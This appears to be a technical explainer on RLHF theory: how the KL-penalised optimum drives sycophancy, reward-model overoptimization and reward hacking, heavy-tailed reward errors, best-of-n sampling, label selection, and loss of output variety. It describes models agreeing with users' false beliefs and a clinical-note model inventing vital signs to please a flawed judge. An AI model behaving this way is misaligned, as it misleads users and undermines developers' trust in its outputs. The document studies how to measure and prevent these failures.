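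A second experiment tested whether sycophancy changes in the predicted direction. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and used a different language model with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. This supports the account fairly strongly, because gaps measured on one model's answers predicted how another model's answers would shift. A version of the second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point, but this is weaker evidence about the cause because the researchers used an existing model and didn't vary its reward.

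They also propose a correction. On prompts that express a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

c = β log(E_ref[exp(r/β) given agreement] / E_ref[exp(r/β) given correction])

or zero if this is negative. In the first example, c is exactly 0.5 and agreement returns to 40%. Among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected optimum. The penalty leaves the relative odds within each group unchanged, so it preserves whatever else the reward model has learned about good corrections.

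The correction can't make a model less sycophantic than its reference model. It also requires a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and a policy may learn to endorse a belief in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

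### Why true quality rises and then falls

The identity also applies when the trait is true quality. Suppose that the learned reward equals true quality q plus an error e. As the penalty weakens, average quality changes at the rate

Cov_λ(q, q + e) = Var_λ(q) + Cov_λ(q, e)

Average quality starts to fall when the policy's higher-scoring answers tend to be its worse ones. Errors that are independent of quality waste some of the optimisation but can't cause this fall. The tilt multiplies each answer's probability by exp(λq) × exp(λe), where q is the answer's quality and e is the error in its reward, so quality and error stay independent and their covariance stays at zero.

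Overrating a rare answer has a different effect. Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.9% of the time and a flawed answer 0.1% of the time. The reward model correctly scores the ordinary answer 0 and the good answer 1, but it scores the flawed answer 2 when its true quality is −1.

| | Good answer | Flawed answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
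|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| β = 0.5 | 43% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| β = 0.35 | 59% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| β = 0.2 | 39% | 59% | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

The learned reward rises throughout, while true quality peaks near β = 0.35 and then collapses. Overoptimization is the stage after the peak.

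Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model against each one and tracked the gold model's score.

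Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The gold score gained was

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger d. More comparisons also helped, but they found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

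Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. This may be because, by the derivation above, an idealised run without a penalty passes through exactly the tilted distributions, with training time in place of 1/β. In such a run, each answer's log probability changes in proportion to its reward minus the current average. PPO follows this path only roughly, and they warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

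Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so these data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that either formula is correct.

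The missing rule for data is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The limit from K is the square-root rule that the tilt gives for normally distributed rewards. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N normal draws lies at most s√(2 log N) above the average. If p is 1%, raising M from 10,000 to 100,000 increases the second limit by only about 20%. They recommend a KL budget that grows as log(pM), which in this example would go from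 4.6 to 6.9.

To test how the amount of data affects the results, researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The highest gold score under best-of-n sampling grew almost in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This relationship explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. Reweighting the sampled answers by the tilt gave nearly the same fits. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well. The researchers added data by adding prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

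The theorem explains why gains level off, but not why quality falls. In its proof, the learned reward is the average true reward given the data, so any policy's expected true score equals its expected learned score. Quality falls only if the reward model makes systematic errors about the answers it scores highest.

Developers can try to limit the damage by lowering uncertain rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a cautious reward, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where the average is over the plausible values of an answer's reward. If these values follow a normal distribution, the formula subtracts their variance divided by 2β from their mean. At β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.3 lowers an answer's reward by 0.45. The method can't help when the reward model is confident but wrong.

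*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the network hardly affect the objective. The paper derives a link between flatness and the reward model's accuracy, and reports higher win rates than with a KL penalty. This improvement is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence.

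### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling needs no training, and theorists can write down its distribution exactly. Let U(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y. If no two answers tie, y wins when the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its reference probability by n U(y)ⁿ⁻¹. Under the reference model U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of log U among the winners is −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

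log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 1.84 for n = 16, but ties make it smaller. For the three drinks, best-of-16 almost never returns water. Coffee and tea tie, so they keep their 2:1 odds if ties break at random, and the divergence is only about 0.105.

For normally distributed rewards, best-of-16 raises the average reward by 1.77 standard deviations, while a tilt with the same divergence raises it by 1.92. Although these averages are close, best-of-n depends only on how the answers rank, while the tilt also depends on the size of the gaps between their rewards. In the first sycophancy example, best-of-16 returns an agreeing answer 99.97% of the time, and it would do so even if agreeing answers earned only 0.001 more reward than the others.

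Best-of-n also can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before, while the tilt has no such limit. In the table's example, best-of-16 returns the flawed answer 1.6% of the time and reaches an average quality of 0.78, higher than any tilt. A large n removes this protection, so best-of-1,000 returns the flawed answer 63% of the time.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, if rewards never tie, the two distributions are identical only if the share of reference answers scoring below any level l, up to a maximum reward b, is exp((l − b)/(β(n − 1))). Most reference answers must then score near the maximum, with a long tail of bad ones.

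They also extend an earlier result about long answers, which assumed that a model draws every token independently. In their version, each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and the reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring stretches of text. If n grows as exp(mδ) for answers of about m tokens and some fixed δ, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilt, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. Because this limit is per token, the distributions over whole answers could still be quite different. The required n is also large, about 22,000 for 1,000 tokens and a δ of only 0.01. The result suggests that the two methods behave similarly, but it doesn't justify treating best-of-16 as a sample from the tilt.

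### Errors with heavy tails

The tilted distribution exists only if Z, the reference model's average of exp(r/β), is finite. If the reward is heavy-tailed, its probability of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, so Z is infinite for every β. The objective then has no maximum, however strong the KL penalty is.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Suppose the chance that the reference model's answer has a reward above t is 1/t³ for t above 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.87. The model then produces an answer with a reward above 10,000 once in a trillion attempts. A policy that produces such answers once in a thousand attempts gains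 about 15 in average reward, at a divergence of only 0.02. If the reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the gain at that divergence would be at most 0.17.

True quality needn't improve at all. If quality has a light-tailed distribution, a policy with a tiny divergence can change average quality only slightly, so the extra reward must come almost entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

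They also looked for heavy tails in actual reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found none that would make a KL penalty ineffective. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. These tests covered two open reward models and a small part of the possible text, so they suggest the problem is unlikely for such models but don't rule it out.

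Light-tailed errors don't reduce quality if they are independent of it, so light tails alone don't explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments depended on quality, as the covariance identity also requires.

A developer could cap the reward, but a cap would remove real differences between very good answers along with the errors. Another option is to replace KL with a different measure of distance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability. Its order-2 version, log Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y), is about 13.8 in the example above, compared with 0.02 for KL. Limiting the order-2 divergence to 0.02 would limit the gain to about 0.12. In the paper's experiments, higher-order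 Rényi penalties kept the learned and gold rewards in closer agreement than a KL penalty did. The researchers created the heavy tails or attacks themselves, so the results don't show that ordinary RLHF needs the change.

Best-of-n keeps the average reward bounded under many heavy-tailed reward distributions because it can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. If the chance that a reward exceeds t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), Zhang and colleagues bound the average reward by a multiple of (log n)^(1/θ). Raising n from 16 to 256 quadruples this bound when θ = 0.5 and increases it by about 41% for a normal distribution, where θ = 2.

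### Which answers experts should label

Labelling typical answers is a poor way to find rare errors. In the table's example, a sample of 100 answers from the reference model has a 90% chance of containing no flawed answer. The reward model would look almost perfect on such a sample, but the tilt at β = 0.1 would produce the flawed answer almost every time.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which answers experts should label if the developer will use the labels to correct a learned reward and then tilt the model towards the corrected one. Their first theorem concerns the loss from optimising the corrected reward instead of the true one, measured by the penalised objective under the true reward. The loss is at most

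C × V / (2β)

V is the variance of the remaining error among answers drawn from the labelling distribution. C is the largest factor by which any tilt between the corrected and the true reward makes an answer more probable than it is under the labelling distribution. If the labelled answers are drawn from the reference model, V can be small while C is enormous.

The true reward is unknown, so the developer specifies a set of plausible rewards around the learned one. For each answer, the "envelope" is the highest probability that any plausible reward's tilt would give it. Labelling answers in proportion to the envelope minimises the worst-case C. Let π_j be the policy tilted towards the current learned reward. The envelope is

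π_j(y) / (π_j(y) + (1 − π_j(y)) exp(−u/β))

where u is the most by which the answer's reward could plausibly rise relative to the others. In other words, the formula multiplies the answer's odds under π_j by exp(u/β). Sampling from the envelope requires a model already optimised against the flawed reward. The developer draws answers from that model and randomly discards some, keeping its rarer answers more often.

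If errors as large as 3 are plausible in the table's example at β = 0.2, the envelope gives each of the three answers about a third of the labels. Ten labels then have a 2% chance of missing the flawed answer, compared with 99% for ten labels from the reference model.

The paper also analyses a case with K bad answers that have a total probability of ε under the reference model. Envelope sampling needs about K log K labels to find them all, and no other method can do much better. Sampling from the reference model needs about 1/ε times as many labels. This analysis assumes that each label corrects the reward for only the labelled answer, so a reward model that generalises well might need far fewer labels.

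In one test, a 4-billion-parameter language model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The automated judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model rewrote the judge's scoring rules after seeing eight labelled notes, and the note-writing model was then trained with DPO against the revised judge.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
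|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on the original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling avoided the harm, but the quality of its outputs was barely higher than the untrained model's. A stronger language model, not a physician, supplied both the labels and the quality scores.

The second test used trivia questions on which the user endorses a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers calculated the tilt exactly instead of training the model. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting it towards a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7% at β = 0.25. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%. The setting was favourable because each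 label fully corrected the judge's score for that answer and the only possible error was the one the researchers had built in.

Simply labelling answers from π_j would also expose many errors, and developers already do something similar when they collect new comparisons between rounds of RLHF. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the envelope's reweighting was needed when the judge overrated several kinds of bad answer to different degrees, because the most overrated kind then dominates π_j and the others rarely appear.

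### Observations that would count against these accounts

The covariance identity is a theorem about tilted distributions, so experiments can test only whether it describes trained models. Researchers could train policies with several penalty weights β and measure the covariance between a trait and the learned reward among each policy's answers to the same prompt. Integrating these covariances over 1/β predicts how much the trait should have grown. If sycophancy grew even though its covariance with the reward was zero at every penalty weight, the tilt couldn't explain the growth. Training on other prompts might instead have made the model more sycophantic on this one, since all prompts share one network. A zero covariance under the reference model alone wouldn't rule out the tilt, because the covariance can change as the policy moves away from the reference.

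The most important measurement for overoptimization is the covariance between learned reward and true quality among the policy's own answers. Quality should begin to fall when that covariance turns negative. If quality began to fall while the covariance was still clearly positive, that would suggest a fault in training, such as a wrong gradient, rather than in the reward model.

Best-of-n is a useful comparison because it uses the same reward model without changing the network. If a trait spread under PPO but not under best-of-n at a similar average reward, training would be a more likely cause than the reward model. The comparison only works if the trait is reasonably common to begin with, since best-of-16 can raise a share of one in a million to at most 16 in a million, even if the reward model strongly favours the trait.

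## Why trained models give less varied answers

A trained language model often gives much the same answer each time someone repeats a question. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF reduces variety among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. Researchers have since proposed several causes. The training objective may favor a narrow distribution, raters may prefer familiar text, random errors may accumulate during training, or supervised fine-tuning may narrow the model before RLHF begins.

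Each cause would need a different remedy. Much of the recent evidence comes from training on checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and may not apply to training on human feedback.

### Three measures of variety

Token entropy is the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the text it writes. Xiao and colleagues reported a token entropy of 1.05 for Llama-2-7B after standard RLHF, which is equivalent to choosing among about three equally likely tokens at each step.

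Entropy can fall without any loss of useful variety. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, by Huang, Yan and colleagues, splits the entropy of whole answers into parts for correct and wrong ones:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ H(correct) + (1 − ρ) H(wrong)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy, and h(ρ) is the entropy of whether an answer is right or wrong, which is at most ln 2. In the mathematics runs, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose wrong answers have an entropy of 60 and correct ones 20. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% then cuts the total entropy from 52.5 to 28.5, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

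Researchers measure variety of meaning by comparing whole answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The average distance between answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 for the pretrained model to 0.12 and 0.11 for the two finished models. The effective number of dissimilar answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

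Variety of wording often increased while variety of meaning fell. On creative writing, one model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 before post-training to 0.80 after it, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Similarity between models is separate from variety within one model. If one model always suggests coffee and another always suggests tea, neither varies its answers, but the two never agree. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The average embedding similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 for 79% of prompts, whereas randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

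Randomly paired answers are a weak comparison because they are mostly about different things. Jiang and colleagues now describe them only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison, pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

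They also re-examined the best-known example, in which models were asked for a metaphor about time and their answers seemed to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. In answers that the original researchers shared, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% weaving. Answers to this prompt therefore do concentrate on one idea, though time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Both studies compared finished models, so they can't show how much of the similarity came from RLHF.

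### What the objective asks for

GX-Chen and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even a perfectly trained model would often lack variety, because the output distribution that maximizes the training objective is itself narrow. They give two reasons.

One reason is that a small β turns slight differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. With β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, if two answers were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The second reason, described earlier, is that answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as before training.

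A small β can remove variety that the reference model had, but equal rewards only preserve an imbalance that was already there. Equal rewards therefore can't explain a loss of variety among equally good answers.

A forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), changes the optimum without changing the odds between equally rewarded answers. Many researchers expected it to protect variety, because a model that minimises a forward divergence tends to cover everything the target covers. But GX-Chen and colleagues show that the gradient of the combined objective isn't the gradient of a forward divergence to any fixed target.

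A forward penalty leaves more probability on lower-scoring answers. In the example with β = 0.001, the slightly worse answer would keep about 0.5%, so most users still wouldn't see it.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have overlooked other divergences for preserving variety in training on checkable answers. The two positions may be compatible, because a forward penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving any of the reference model's answers falls toward zero. The penalty could therefore keep the policy from accidentally losing answers during training, even where it leaves the ideal odds unchanged.

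### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead, with a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that the reference model gives most often. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

while the others keep their original rewards. In the tilted distribution, the last term cancels the answer's reference probability, so all good answers become equally likely. For the drinks at β = 1, with coffee and tea counted as good, tea gets a bonus of ln 2, and the optimum becomes 0.48 for coffee, 0.48 for tea and 0.04 for water.

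Like preference matching, MARA counts each wording as a separate answer. But in practice it compares only answers the policy has just sampled, which limits the problem this causes.

In one test, Qwen2.5-3B earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one run ended up with a single answer, usually the "1" that the original model favoured. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers almost equally often.

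This shows that MARA can work when a program checks the answers, but the ordinary runs don't fit the theory well. The two numbers earned equal rewards, so the optimum keeps their original odds. Unless the original model hardly ever wrote "2", a run that gives only 1s has gone past the optimum, and one that gives only 2s has moved in the wrong direction, so something in the training process must have contributed.

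Another test was closer to RLHF because it used a learned reward model. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on users' chat prompts and evaluated it on creative questions. RLOO, like GRPO, compares answers within a group.

| Training | Reward from a separate model | Distinct answers | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
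| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA with a forward penalty produced the most functionally distinct answers, ahead of RLOO by about twice the standard error of the difference. Under every method, the answers varied less in meaning, as measured with embeddings, than the untrained model's did. The ordinary methods lost very few distinct answers in this test, so MARA had little collapse to prevent.

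### When frequent answers gain faster

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* blames the objective for a different reason. Its theorem concerns a policy with one adjustable number per outcome, trained by following the gradient of average reward. The log odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more common one gains faster.

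Training can reduce variety even among equally good answers. Suppose a model starts out answering "coffee", "tea" and "water" with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that coffee and tea earn a reward of 1 while water earns 0. By direct calculation, the odds of coffee over tea rise from 2:1 to about 4:1 by the time the probability of water has fallen to 1%, and to about 10:1 by the time it has fallen to 0.1%.

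The paper presents the collapse as a property of the objective, regardless of the training algorithm. That seems too strong. In the idealised run from the previous section, each answer's log probability changes in proportion to a, without the factor p, and coffee stays at 2:1 over tea throughout. The objective is the same in both cases and permits collapse, but the update rule determines whether it happens.

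The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's current probability. Each outcome's probability then settles at a value proportional to its reward, provided no reward is negative. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, the correction reduced the error in the final distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the reduction was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

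One difficulty in applying this to human feedback is that the target depends on the zero point of the rewards, which comparisons don't fix. Rewards of ln 2, ln 2 and 0 would give the drinks shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while adding 1 to each reward would give 0.39, 0.39 and 0.23. Making the shares proportional to exp(r) instead of r would avoid the problem and, in theory, produce exactly the human shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

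The other difficulty is estimating an outcome's probability. The method counts how often each outcome occurs in a group of samples, which works for numbers or grid positions. Long written answers almost never repeat, so unless the developer first grouped them by meaning, all the samples would get the same scaling and the method would have no effect. *Expected Return causes Mode collapse in RL*, a conference presentation of the same work by Sinha, Elango and Liu, adds that the method suits GRPO but can't replace algorithms like PPO, which InstructGPT used.

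### Whether raters prefer familiar text

Raters may also choose familiar text over equally good but unusual text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias and treats it as a fault in the data that would affect both RLHF and DPO.

Suppose the learned reward is true quality q plus a bonus for text that the reference model considers likely:

r(y) = q(y) + a log π_ref(y)

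where a measures the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the tilted distribution gives an optimum proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

The bias therefore raises the reference model's odds between equally good answers to the power 1 + a/β, which sharpens the distribution. MARA instead sets this power to zero for good answers, which makes them equally likely.

Even a weak bias could have a large effect. If a = 0.1 and the reference model makes coffee twice as likely as an equally good tea, raters would choose coffee only 51.7% of the time. A survey would need several thousand comparisons to detect that preference reliably. Yet at β = 0.05, the power is 3, and the odds of coffee over tea rise from 2:1 to 8:1. At β = 0.01, they exceed 2,000:1.

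The formula can't hold unchanged for long texts. Two good essays can easily differ by 50 in log probability, and with a = 0.1 raters would then choose the more probable essay 99.3% of the time. A more plausible bias would depend on the average probability per token, or would level off.

The bias may come from the reward model instead of the raters. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical comparisons still differed in ways that reflected their pretrained models' word probabilities. To separate the two sources, researchers could ask people to compare answers of equal quality and test whether the difference in log π_ref predicts their choices. They could then check whether it predicts the reward model's preferences more strongly.

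Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from 2025, tries to recover variety without further training. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five, with a probability for each, then draws one from the list.

The method's success wouldn't confirm that raters caused the collapse, since the method only requires that the model can still produce other answers. The stated probabilities may not be the reason it helps, either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions to compare the method with just asking for many answers. The table shows the percentage of possible answers covered by up to 100 responses, with the instruction in either the user's prompt or the system prompt, where developers put general instructions.

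| Model and placement | Asking for many answers | Asking for probabilities too |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's prompt | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o, user's prompt | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3 | 77.6 |

Probabilities helped in three cases and hurt in one. The placement of the instruction mattered more for GPT-4o than whether it mentioned probabilities.

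### How sampling noise can accumulate

Variety can shrink even when all answers get the same reward. Suppose a model outputs "coffee" and "tea" equally often, and a random error in one training step moves the split to 60:40 or 40:60 with equal probability. On average, the probability of "coffee" is still 50%, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in either case. The next step samples from the changed model, so nothing in the training tends to restore the even split.

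Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with a reward of 1 for each. The average update is zero because every answer gets the same reward, but each individual update is random. If entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update, expected entropy can't rise, and it falls if the concavity is strict and the updates vary. The guaranteed fall per step is proportional to the square of the step size and inversely proportional to the number of samples.

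The concavity condition can fail even for a model whose only parameter is the log odds between two answers. The model's entropy is concave only while the more common answer has a probability below about 82%. Above that probability, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the next step will lower expected entropy.

A common explanation for falling entropy is that models sample likely answers more often and so reinforce them more. In one test of whether noise alone could lower entropy, every sample was given a reward of −1. This punished likely answers most, which should have spread the distribution out. Entropy rose in many individual steps, but occasional large drops outweighed the increases, so it fell over the long run.

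This result supports the theory, but it comes from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on school mathematics problems with a single random seed. The setup also made noise unusually important. Algorithms like GRPO subtract the group's average reward as a baseline, so if every answer earned −1, the update would be zero. In separate runs on checkable answers, Huang and colleagues found that subtracting such a baseline slowed the fall in entropy, as the theory predicts.

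Their remedy, conditional KL regularisation, penalises changes in the distribution *among correct answers* but not changes in accuracy. For each correct sample, the algorithm computes log(π/π_ref), subtracts the average for all correct samples in the group, and penalises the difference. If accuracy rises from 20% to 80% while the relative probabilities among the correct answers and among the wrong ones stay the same, the ordinary KL divergence is 0.83 and the conditional one is zero.

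In training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, a conditional penalty with a weight of 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with a weight of 0.3, and accuracy was higher. With right-or-wrong rewards, the tilted distribution already keeps the starting model's relative odds among correct answers, so the conditional penalty doesn't change the target for those odds. It seems to help by limiting drift away from them during training without holding back accuracy. Human feedback doesn't define a clear set of correct answers, so a developer would need something like MARA's threshold to define one before using the conditional penalty.

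*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model came to solve fewer problems over many attempts after its single-attempt success rate had nearly stopped improving. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data and tested on two harder benchmarks. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its success rate on a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

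By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its 256-attempt score rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Noise and the faster growth of frequent answers could each explain part of the decline, and this experiment doesn't separate the two.

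### How much supervised fine-tuning contributes

The reference model has usually already had supervised fine-tuning, which can reduce variety before RLHF tilts the distribution. If most of the example answers suggest coffee, the model learns to suggest coffee. Supervised training minimises a forward divergence, which pushes the model to cover all the answers in its dataset, but its answers will still lack variety if the dataset does.

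Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the answers varied in meaning after each training stage in three lines of Olmo 3 models. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows each change as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
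|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss of variety in both lines that used it. The Think examples came from only two other language models, which may explain the steep drop. The Instruct line started from the narrowed Think model and regained some variety through training on examples from more sources, so its −38 combines a large loss and a partial recovery. DPO then removed more variety from the Instruct models than from the Think models, perhaps because the Instruct models had more left.

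These figures come from one model family and don't measure standard RLHF. The reinforcement learning stage in the Think and Instruct lines used checkable rewards and no KL penalty. DPO is the closest stage to RLHF, but a language model judged some of its comparisons. Some of the variety that the RL-Zero models kept came with lower quality, as they solved 50–61% of grade-school mathematics problems compared with 93% for Think.

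Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers, 83% of the loss remained for following formatting instructions, 57–64% for mathematics, and less than 10% for one set of programming problems. Creative writing had no wrong answers to remove. Both finished models lost about 63% of their variety there, but a language-model judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

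*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measures the variety of language models' stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels. Variety increased with model size among pretrained models but decreased with size among instruction-tuned models. Asking for several stories at once reduced the gap but did not close it.

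That comparison used publicly released models, which often have preference training as well as supervised fine-tuning. The researchers' own supervised fine-tuning runs isolate the cause better. The more closely a model fitted the example answers, the less varied its stories were, and adding more examples reduced variety further. Larger models can fit the examples more closely, which would explain why they lose more variety.

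Springer and colleagues propose separating the choice of what to write from the choice of how to write it. During pretraining, each document follows a short annotation of its topic, domain, actions and entities. During fine-tuning, the model is given annotations of the example answers but isn't trained to predict them, so the examples can change how it writes without directly changing which subjects it chooses. When answering a prompt, the model first writes an annotation and then an answer that fits it.

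This method removed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the fine-tuned and pretrained versions of a 2.5-billion-parameter model. The result is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning narrows the choice of subject, and that developers can prevent much of this narrowing. But the method requires changes to pretraining, so it can't restore variety to an existing model.

### Telling the causes apart

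The proposed causes are largely compatible, and some would multiply each other's effects. Suppose a pretrained model answers "coffee" twice as often as "tea", and supervised fine-tuning raises this ratio to 5:1. If raters then prefer familiar text with a = β, the RLHF optimum squares the ratio to 25:1. Noise could then raise or lower it.

Pairs of equally good answers are the most useful for separating the causes.

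| Cause | Predicted effect on the odds | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Small β | None if the learned rewards are equal; small differences grow by 1/β | A larger β |
| Preference for familiar text | The log odds grow by a factor of 1 + a/β | Removing the familiarity bonus from the reward |
| Faster growth of frequent answers | The leading answer gains even with exactly equal rewards | Inverse probability scaling or a different update rule |
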